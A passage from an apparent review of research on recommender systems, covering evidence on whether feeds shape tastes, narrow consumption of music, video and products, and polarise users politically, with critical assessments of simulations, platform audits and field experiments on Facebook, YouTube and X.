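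In another of Curmei's simulations, the user's taste moves towards items that beat expectations and away from those that disappoint. A greedy system begins by recommending something the user likes. Each success strengthens the taste, and expectations rise to match. Then a small disappointment starts a downward spiral, and the user becomes bored until something else surprises them. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and did not test the model on data from a platform.

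### Evidence from people

In an experiment with comics, Leqi and colleagues showed that the order of recommendations can change enjoyment within half an hour. They chose comics partly because most people have no strong feelings about them beforehand, and suggested that recommendations might have little effect on tastes in music, where preferences are firmer. The session was also too short to show whether any change would last.

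Lasting changes in behaviour are also hard to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote a social good raised engagement even after it ended. The recommender seems to have caused this lasting increase, because it had learned from people's responses to the campaign and rearranged their feeds by category. Researchers who looked only at behaviour might have concluded that the campaign had changed the users, when much of the change was in what the system showed them.

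Two longer studies of music come closer to measuring taste. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed more than 300 Spotify users for six weeks. Each chose an unfamiliar or less familiar genre from a list and received playlists from it in four sessions. By the end, the tracks they played most on Spotify had moved somewhat closer to the genre. The playlists may not have caused this, because everyone in the study received them and people who volunteer to explore a genre might have moved towards it anyway. Plays of the study's own playlists may also have counted towards participants' most-played tracks. The researchers randomly gave some people a first playlist close to their existing taste and others one more typical of the genre. The type of first playlist affected how much personalisation people chose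 in the second session, but the effect then faded.

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) studied 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who mostly did not know or like electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. A randomly chosen half got more varied mixes. The researchers measured attitudes before, during and four weeks after this period. Participants became more open to the genre, and both their favourable and unfavourable preconceptions about it weakened.

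The four-week wait makes this the more convincing study, since a passing mood or fatigue would probably have gone by then. But both groups heard electronic music, so the random assignment tests the effect of variety, not of exposure itself. Participants were also paid to listen, whereas someone using an ordinary app could have skipped the first mix and never heard another. In both studies, the recommendations led people towards music outside their usual taste, so neither tested the central claim of the reinforcement models, that showing people more of what they already like makes them like it more.

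## How far recommendations narrow what people consume

A feed may change what people watch, play and buy, whether or not it changes what they like. Researchers have looked for this effect in simulations, company records, an experiment on Spotify and feeds served to automated accounts. They have found both narrowing and widening, partly because they measured different things and made different comparisons.

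### Narrow diets and similar diets

Anwar and colleagues divide inter-user diversity by intra-user diversity to measure the filter bubble effect, and combine the same two quantities in a measure of homogeneity. If $\mu_j$ is the average position of user $j$'s items on the genre scale and $\sigma_j^2$ is their variance, then

$$\text{filter bubble effect} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_j)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]}, \qquad \text{homogeneity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_j)^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_j^2]^2}}$$

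Here are both measures for two invented populations, each with two listeners who play three episodes:

| Population | Episodes played | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pair | 4, 5, 6 and 5, 6, 7 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 1.40 |
| Broad pair | 0, 4, 8 and 4, 8, 12 | 4 | 10.67 | 0.375 | 0.09 |

Both pairs have the same filter bubble effect, although the broad pair's episodes cover four times as much of the scale and are one-sixteenth as homogeneous.

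Filter bubbles and homogeneity can rise or fall together, although earlier researchers assumed that weakening filter bubbles would make people more alike. Their assumption holds if the variety in what each person consumes stays the same and only people's averages move closer together. But if the averages stay the same, both effects rise when each person's variety shrinks and fall when it grows. People who give up their various niche interests for the same few hits each consume a narrower range and become more alike.

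However, this measure of homogeneity can mislead. If both listeners played the same three episodes, at points 0, 6 and 12, their listening would be identical, but the measure would be only 0.04, lower than for the broad pair. Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which measures shared items directly.

But the Jaccard index rises when people consume more. Two people who each pick 10 songs at random from 100 will share about one, for an index of about 0.05. If each picks 50, they will share about 25, and the index will be about 0.33. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) adjusts for this in measuring what happens when people take up Spotify. They play a larger set of music, which by itself makes them more likely to overlap with others, but with the adjustment, the study found that their listening became less alike. Spotify gave them a huge catalogue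 as well as recommendations, so the recommender may not have caused the change.

### People who narrow by themselves

People can also come to consume a narrow range of items without a recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who each choose 20 items, one at a time, from 200 arranged in a circle, where neighbouring items tend to have similar values. Users learn an item's value to them only by trying it, and each trial changes what they expect from similar items.

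Suppose a user expects every film to be worth zero and then watches one worth 0.5. If the correlation between neighbouring films is 0.5, the user now expects 0.25 from a neighbouring film and 0.125 from a film two places away, so the neighbour looks best. If the film is worth −0.5 instead, those expectations become −0.25 and −0.125, and the more distant film looks better. A cautious user may still choose the neighbour, because its value is less uncertain. In the simulation, the choices of users without recommendations became closer and closer together, and cautious users' choices narrowed the most.

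The recommender in this model has information on how much people in general value each item, but not on how each user's tastes differ from that. It combines this information with the user's own expectations. Its recommendations led users to good items they would not have considered, which partly offset the narrowing and made them better off. They also led different users to the same items, so users' choices overlapped more than they did without recommendations.

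In this simulation, among users who had no recommendations and did not mind risk, those who consumed a wider variety of items tended to be worse off. Users who liked what they tried went on to choose similar items, while disappointed users kept trying different ones.

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each chose one new item in each of 100 rounds. An item's value to a user was its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste, and users had only a rough idea of both. The simulated recommender gave them extra information about each item. Compared with no recommendations, different kinds of information had these effects:

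| Information given to users | Inter-user diversity | Intra-user diversity | Filter bubble effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True genre, with or without true quality | Higher | Lower | Stronger |
| True quality only | Lower | Higher | Weaker |
| What other users had consumed | Much lower | Little changed | Much weaker |

The last row is closest to real recommenders. Most users had tastes near the middle of the scale, so items there collected the most plays, and the recommender then steered everyone towards them. This made users more alike, which weakened the filter bubble effect, but the average user's consumption did not become more varied. Accurate information about genre narrowed what people consumed by helping them find what suited them. Narrow consumption may therefore mean that a recommender is working well for someone with narrow tastes.

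In both simulations, users could choose any item they had not already tried, and the recommender only added information. On a real feed, the ranking largely determines which items a person sees. So neither simulation tests what happens when a system stops showing someone a whole subject, as Ruth's podcast app did with history.

### Films, songs and podcasts

Aridor and colleagues wanted to explain a result from the film site MovieLens. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen et al., 2014) had found that people watched increasingly similar films even when recommendations did not guide their choices, and that recommendations could make their viewing more varied. But users chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may already have been more adventurous.

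Records from Spotify seemed to show the opposite. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, measured how similar each person's songs were to one another. According to a later summary by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, the songs people found for themselves were more varied than the ones algorithms chose. People who came to listen to more varied songs did so by relying less on algorithms. Here too, people's own choices could explain the difference. Someone might use an algorithmic playlist for background music while working, and search for songs when they feel curious.

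Holtz and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify put a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen for 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For about half of them, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

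Personalisation raised podcast plays on Spotify by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried podcasts. Among those who played at least one, variety across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Differences between listeners were 6.0% greater. Each person's listening was therefore narrower and less like other people's, as the filter bubble theory predicts.

The 11.5% figure alone does not show that personalisation narrowed anyone's listening. Personalisation attracted people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and they may have listened differently from the rest. If non-listeners are included and counted as having zero variety, average variety was 21.2% higher in the personalised group, because more people in it listened to something.

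To get around this, Holtz and colleagues used listeners' age, gender and account age to estimate who would have listened under either system. Among those people, personalisation lowered entropy by 0.07, about a tenth of the difference between playing one category and dividing plays equally between two. This is better evidence of narrowing, although it assumes that those three facts capture the relevant differences between listeners.

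The way Spotify labels podcasts may also have affected the result. One show, "World's Best Parents", has four category tags, so each play counts as a quarter of a play in each category. By this measure, someone who plays only that show has more varied listening than someone who plays three shows from three different categories. Holtz and colleagues could not determine how much of the narrowing arose because the personalised group played shows with fewer tags. There was also little listening to measure, with about eight podcasts played per 100 people in the comparison group and about ten in the personalised group during the two weeks.

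The experiment did not test a feedback loop, because the suggestions stayed the same for two weeks and the shelf disappeared once someone played or followed a podcast. People in the personalised group also played a slightly less varied selection from other parts of the app, which Holtz and colleagues interpret as a sign that recommendations might influence what people look for on their own. But the effects shrank quickly after the trial, so the experiment gives little reason to think that tastes had changed.

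Other field experiments have produced conflicting results. According to Holtz and colleagues, Claussen and colleagues found in 2019 that personalisation narrowed what individuals read on a news site. In the same year, Lee and Hosanagar found that introducing a recommender left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or slightly higher, but made purchases across all customers less varied. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. The baselines also differed. Spotify compared personalised suggestions with a list of popular podcasts, whereas Lee and Hosanagar compared having a recommender with having none. Personalised suggestions could be narrower than a list of popular items and still broader than what people would find alone.

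### Automated accounts on short-video apps

Because outside researchers can rarely run experiments inside a platform, and recording what real people watch is expensive and intrusive, many now use automated accounts. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts through servers in the United States in September 2025 and January 2026. They assigned each account an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and set most of them to watch cooking videos too, as a neutral comparison.

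The accounts first searched for videos on their subjects and watched 25 on each. A day later, they began scrolling through the "For You" feed for up to about an hour a day, over 15 days in most cases. A language model used each video's description and audio transcript to decide whether it matched the account's subjects. The accounts watched every matching video to the end, liked and bookmarked it, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

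In one group of 32 accounts, each began with both cooking and one of the contested subjects. Videos on either subject quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but almost all were about cooking. Another 32 accounts began with only a contested subject, but watched cooking videos whenever any appeared. The eight that began with US politics received a total of 5,117 videos on it, compared with 735 for flat-earth theories, 126 for vaccination and 6 for climate change. Cooking eventually dominated the feeds of accounts that began with any of the last three subjects.

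Personalisation narrowed the feeds quickly but did not strengthen every interest equally. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines were roughly as popular as those about US politics. TikTok may deliberately limit subjects that attract misinformation. The feeds also widened at times. On the accounts that began with politics, the share of matching videos fell to about 20% towards the end of the third and sixth days before recovering.

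The accounts in *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imitated real people more closely. The researchers recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos, interviewed them with an automated system, and trained an AI model to predict how long each person would watch a video. They let the model use new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. After 800 videos, the number of categories in a run of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one simulated viewer and 40% for the other.

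There was no account without personalisation for comparison. A platform may start by showing new users an unusually wide mixture to find out what they like, so some of the fall might reflect the end of that stage. The model also imitated the viewers only roughly. Its predictions of viewing time were off by an average of 5.1 seconds for one viewer, who watched a typical video for 7.8 seconds, and by 19.1 seconds for the other, who watched for 21.9 seconds on average.

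Zhao and colleagues also tested how hard it was to leave a filter bubble. On accounts that had already adapted to a viewer, the model watched 400 videos with its usual habits, then another 400 in which it lingered on videos it would have skipped and skipped those it would have watched. They scored the difference between the categories shown in the two periods from 0 (identical mixtures) to 1 (no overlap). The scores were 0.34 and 0.27 on Bilibili, 0.27 and 0.24 on Kuaishou, and 0.29 and 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For one viewer on Bilibili, the leading comedy category fell from 17.5% of videos to 6.25%.

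These results suggest that the feeds responded to the change but kept part of the old mixture. To interpret the scores properly, the researchers would need to know how much a feed changes over 400 videos when the viewer's habits stay the same. Because the test had only two viewers, a larger one could easily rank the platforms differently.

### What automated accounts cannot show

Automated accounts can show how a platform responds to a particular pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way, and the behaviour in these audits can be extreme. The two people in the PersonaAct recordings liked only 6.5% of the videos they watched, whereas the TikTok accounts liked every video that matched their interests. Such strong, consistent signals may narrow a feed faster than a person's behaviour would.

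These automated accounts also have no interests beyond the ones the researchers gave them. If an account is set up to watch only politics and cooking, a feed that is 80% politics and cooking matches its interests. A real person with the same viewing record might also like history but have seen too little of it to react. Researchers could ask that person what was missing, or offer some history and see whether they watched it. Doing this with an automated account would only test the researchers' own instructions.

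The accounts also do not get bored, develop new tastes or leave for another app unless their designers program them to. The TikTok accounts showed the same preference for cooking videos on the last day as on the first. A person who had tired of cooking might have skipped some, which might have widened the feed. Each account uses only one app, so it cannot be used to measure how varied a person's overall media diet is.

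An audit must compare accounts that behave differently on the same system to separate the system's effect from the user's. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of this kind, based on data about films and books, with language models in place of users. The researchers told the simulated users to explore in one run and to rely on the recommendations in another. They then divided the number of categories the system showed the explorers by the number it showed the reliant users. If explorers saw 12 categories and reliant users saw 8, the score would be 1.5. A score near 1 would mean that exploring made little difference.

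In one comparison, switching from typical users to explorers changed the variety of recommendations more than switching algorithms did. A fall in variety is therefore weak evidence about an algorithm unless the users behave in the same way.

A recommender that chose completely at random would score about 1 on this measure, the result for a severe filter bubble, because it would ignore what users did. Yet its lists would be about as varied as possible. Feng and colleagues also report that a little randomness does not help users escape the bubble. But if random items raised the totals in the example from 12 and 8 to 18 and 12, the score would still be 1.5, even though everyone was seeing 50% more categories.

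### Narrowing within a subject

Broad categories such as sport and comedy can hide changes within them. If someone divides their viewing equally among four subjects, and each subject equally among four topics, the entropy of their viewing is 2 bits by subject and 4 bits by topic. If they later watch only one topic in each subject, such as a single football team within sport, entropy by topic falls to 2 bits while entropy by subject stays the same.

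In *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) looked for this kind of narrowing in a year of records from a large Chinese short-video app. The records covered 400 million interactions by 400,000 people who had all joined on the same day. The videos were labelled at three levels, with 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and 512 at the finest level. For each week, they calculated the share of categories at each level that a person had watched.

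Over the year, almost the opposite of the football example happened. People watched fewer broad categories and somewhat more middle-level ones, while the number of categories at the finest level changed little. Someone might watch less film and music and more gaming, for example, but explore more kinds of game. (The paper's discussion section reverses the first two trends, but its weekly results show the trends described here.)

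People typically watched videos from about 20% of the broad categories, but from less than 10% of those at the two finer levels. This gap is evidence that broad categories hide narrow viewing, but much of it is unavoidable. Someone who watched 50 videos in a week, each in a different category, could cover 86% of the broad categories but only 10% of the finest. Sukiennik and colleagues also point out that a person who never watches sport misses every category within it.

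The fall in broad categories is also hard to interpret. The number of categories would drop if people watched fewer videos as the year went on. The records leave out videos that people skipped immediately, so they describe what people watched rather than everything the app showed them. Because everyone used the personalised feed, the records cannot show how far people would have narrowed without it.

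Sukiennik and colleagues also report that the proportion of people in a filter bubble stayed largely constant. But they counted anyone who had watched fewer categories than the median user that week as being in a bubble. Close to half of all users will usually be below the median, so the proportion could stay constant even if everyone's viewing had narrowed.

*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) also compares users with the median over seven days. The proportion of users in a filter bubble was stable among those who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. This is only weak evidence that light users are more vulnerable to filter bubbles, because someone who watches two videos a day is unlikely to cover many categories.

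*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example of how narrowing within a subject might begin. A simulated viewer interested in history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it was about a different topic. The language model may have produced this behaviour because it makes a plausible story. Researchers would have to look for the same sequence in real viewing records to find out how common it is.

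### Recommenders that generate item codes

Some platforms have begun to use generative recommenders. A conventional recommender gives each item its own identifier and scores the candidates, whereas a generative one represents each item as a short sequence of codes and produces the codes one at a time, as a language model produces words. The first code usually narrows the choice to a broad region of the catalogue, and later codes narrow it further. Many items share the same first code, so if the system begins to favour a few first codes, large parts of the catalogue may rarely be recommended.

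*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative systems with two conventional ones. Language models again simulated the users, with profiles based on the purchase histories of about 4,900 people who bought office products on Amazon and 19,400 who bought toys and games. In each of 15 cycles, a system showed every simulated shopper five products, the shopper chose one, and the system retrained on the choices.

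The variety of categories fell in most cases, and usually more slowly under the generative systems. The researchers also measured how far different shoppers' recommendations overlapped. After 15 cycles, the average Jaccard index was:

| System | Type | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
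| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to information cocoons than conventional ones. Their results for office products fit that conclusion, but for toys OneRec ended with more overlap than either conventional system. Recommendations from all four systems also became more concentrated on a small set of products.

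The generative systems lost more variety in their first codes than in their third. For office products, the entropy of TIGER's first code fell by 54%, compared with 13% for its third. The share of its recommendations covered by the ten most common first codes rose from 27% at the start to 87% by the end. TIGER's recommendations therefore came from fewer regions of the catalogue, but kept much of the variety within each region. OneRec's entropy fell by 18% for the first code and 13% for the third. On toys, the largest version of OneRec kept about twice as many first codes in use as the smallest.

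The simulated shoppers had to choose one of the five products every time, so even a poor list produced a purchase for the system to learn from, whereas a real shopper could have bought nothing. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not check the simulated choices against those of real shoppers, so small differences between the systems may not be reliable. They also had no group that shopped without recommendations, so the results compare recommenders with one another but do not show how much these shoppers would have narrowed their purchases on their own.

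## Whether ranked feeds create political echo chambers

Critics of ranked feeds worry more about politics than shopping. A shopper who is shown only a few kinds of toy loses little, but one-sided political content might harden people's views and set them against their opponents. This concern holds only if ranking changes the political content people see, that content changes what they think or feel, and those attitudes change what they do. A feed full of attacks on rent control might make someone surer of their view without changing how they vote.

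### What ranking does to political exposure

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), an early large study by Facebook researchers, examined 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. It compared the news stories that users' friends shared, the stories that reached users' feeds and the stories that users clicked on. Ranking reduced exposure to stories from the other side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. Users' own choice of what to click reduced it by a further 17% for conservatives and 6% for liberals.

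Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice mattered more than ranking, but this was true of conservatives and not of liberals. Much of the sorting had already happened when people chose their friends. The study also covered only users who state their politics on Facebook, and because few people do, they may not have been typical.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied all 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States in 2020, using software to estimate each person's political leaning. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

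These figures combine the effects of friendship, group membership and ranking. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of ranking by giving a random group of users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Without the usual ranking, Facebook users saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, as the filter bubble theory predicts. They also saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and less uncivil content.

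On X, ranking had a different effect. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The algorithmic feed also raised the conservative share of political content from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Ranking favoured activists who agreed with the user, but it did not simply show people more of their own side. Milli and colleagues found in their audit of X that the tone changed too.

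Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, analysed the transcripts of videos that YouTube recommended on two political issues. They did not find the commonly feared "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. But the recommendations they collected took no account of anyone's viewing history, so they could not have detected a drift that depends on personalisation. An earlier audit, using automated accounts that built up viewing histories, found a small increase in extremity.

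### The 2020 election experiments

Nyhan and colleagues also tested the second link, in an experiment with 23,377 consenting users that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups for a randomly chosen half of the users. The share of content they saw from these sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% for the other half. The share from politically opposed sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically neutral sources supplied most of the replacement content. Users whose feeds were changed also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

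The experiment had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including how extreme people's views were, whether they believed false claims, and how hostile they were towards supporters of the other party (affective polarisation). Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD. Guess and colleagues likewise found that three months of chronological feeds did not significantly change political attitudes or knowledge.

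The one-third cut in like-minded content probably removed only three or four political items a day from the average participant's feed. The average participant in the comparison group saw 267 items a day. If 6.9% of these were political and 55% of the political items came from like-minded sources, as for the median Facebook user, that participant saw about ten like-minded political items a day. Participants could also still hear the same views from friends and on television.

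Meta employees collaborated on the two studies, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The main dispute is about temporary changes Facebook made to its ranking around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feed, so readers of the chronological-feed study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking limits misinformation.

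This criticism is mostly about exposure, but it also makes the finding on attitudes harder to generalise. Guess and colleagues compared chronological feeds with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, and the usual version might have affected people more. This is less of a problem for the experiment on like-minded sources, because the emergency measures applied to both groups.

An effect too small to detect in three months could still matter over many years. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020. An effect of 0.03 SD looks small by comparison, but the experiments changed each participant's feed for only a few months and did not change the feeds of their friends and family, so the total effect of social media could be many times larger.

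However, other evidence suggests that social media is not the main cause of rising political polarisation in the United States. The rise began decades before Facebook existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it was greatest among the groups least likely to use the internet, and several other countries with widespread internet access had no comparable rise.

### Slanted recommendations

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly for ethical reasons, and an increase might have had a larger effect. Liu and colleagues tested an increase on a website that imitated YouTube. Participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each following video from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched in the balanced version, compared with three in the slanted version. Each person could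 watch up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted version changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Across three studies with about 6,000 participants in the final analysis, the slant caused significant shifts only in one of the two studies on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 points further to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05 points in the same direction. A fourth study tested the rabbit hole effect directly by assigning people a fixed sequence of videos. People whose videos became steadily more extreme changed their views no more than those whose videos stayed at the same level.

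Among moderates who received slanted recommendations, those who began with a conservative video did end up more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, so the study could detect persuasion when it occurred.

But the slanted version changed what people watched only slightly. Liberals chose like-minded videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives 12 points more often. Since each person made at most four choices, liberals watched about a quarter of a video more from their own side, and conservatives about half a video more. The results are good evidence against the claim that YouTube rapidly radicalises ordinary viewers, but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence about the effects of years of one-sided viewing.

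### Hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. They changed the tone of people's feeds with a browser extension that could reorder posts as the feed loaded. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

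After three days of ordinary use, the researchers ran two parallel week-long experiments. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for a random group, cutting their exposure to these posts by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it inserted extra flagged posts that agreed with the user's politics, raising exposure by 23%.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees higher (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 degrees lower (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. But ratings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as the researchers had predicted, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results.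 The version that *Science* published in 2025 also found a change of about two degrees in each direction, according to Northeastern University.

Those surveys also found that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed. This effect probably did not last, since the difference in mood had gone by the final survey. Because the first experiment demoted hostile posts from both sides, it shows that hostility in a feed can affect how people see their opponents, but not that hearing mostly from their own side does.

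Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test of the same general idea. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Besides a control group, there were five versions:

- one raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
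- another did the same and also lowered posts with insults or moral outrage
- a third added posts that went against political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position
- a fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- a fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Across all five versions, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. When analysed separately, only the second and fifth versions had statistically significant effects. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, with each change under half a minute a day. They also reported somewhat worse experiences of social media.

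The extension could not alter feeds on phones, which may have diluted the effect. The final survey received only 3,739 responses, although the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In all these experiments, researchers altered an existing feed or built an imitation, but Gauthier and colleagues used the two feeds that X offered in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the study tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

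Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. People who turned it on were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Turning the algorithm off did not move views back; the estimated change was 0.02 SD, well within the range of chance. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

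Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people followed. At the end of the experiment, 11.7% of those who had turned the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. People who discover an activist through the algorithm and follow them will keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed. The researchers checked this by examining what people's chronological feeds would contain after the experiment, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had turned the algorithm on.

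This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not fully test it, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who began with the chronological feed had also chosen it. They tended to be older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users might have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

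Republicans and independents seem to have moved right, while Democrats hardly moved. This only partly fits the echo chamber theory, which predicts that Republicans would move right and Democrats left. The sample was too small to compare these groups reliably, but the pattern suggests that the algorithm reinforced some people's views and persuaded others who had no firm side.

### Why the results differ

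| Experiment | Where | How long | What changed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Chronological feed | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube | 23 minutes | More recommendations on the same side | Almost none |
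| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Up to 6 months | More constructive posts or news | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |

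The amount of politics in the feed explains these differences better than duration alone, since a week on X had an effect that three months on Facebook did not. Political posts made up about half of the algorithmic feed in Gauthier and colleagues' study and a third of the feeds in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which excluded people who saw very little politics. On Facebook the usual share was about 7%, so changing the ranking there affected fewer political posts.

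Experiments that changed the tone of political content, or added news, have affected feelings towards the other party more than those that changed the content's source or order. Nyhan and colleagues demoted content according to who had posted it, so a like-minded cousin's holiday photos were demoted along with the cousin's political posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected individual hostile posts.

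Most of the people in these experiments had used ranked feeds for years, and those who stopped using them kept the friends and accounts they had added. Removing ranking from such people tests whether its effects disappear quickly, rather than whether it had any effect in the first place.

The results also conflict less than they appear to in headlines. Stray and colleagues report a 0.027 SD reduction in polarisation, while Nyhan and colleagues describe estimates of about that size as no measurable effect. Both results are consistent with ranking changes having small effects on partisan hostility over several months.

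### From attitudes to behaviour

There is much less evidence on the third link. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the polarisation index fell, but people's support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change. Political scientists disagree about whether disliking the other party makes people more willing to accept violence or break democratic rules, so a small change in warmth towards that party may have no effect on either.

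In the experiment on like-minded sources, the measure closest to political behaviour combined people's votes with their opinions of the candidates. People who saw less like-minded content became, if anything, slightly more loyal to their side, by 0.056 SD. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to what the echo chamber theory predicts.

Behaviour on the platforms is easier to observe. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people reposted or liked posts, even though their feelings about the other party had changed. The people who turned on X's algorithm followed more conservative accounts, but this may have caused their change in opinion rather than resulted from it.

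### Is the echo chamber a myth?

Axel Bruns argues in *Filter bubble* that the fear that ranked feeds create political echo chambers is largely a moral panic, which makes technology a scapegoat for political divisions that have deeper causes. Most people get their news from many places. Strong partisans often know their opponents' arguments well, because they seek them out to attack them. Bruns thinks researchers should ask why people who see the same information interpret it so differently.

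The Facebook data give this argument some support, since only a minority of users got nearly all their content from like-minded sources. A 2018 experiment also supports it. Chris Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side, and after a month, Republicans had become more conservative. If isolation were the main problem, contact with the other side should have made people more moderate.

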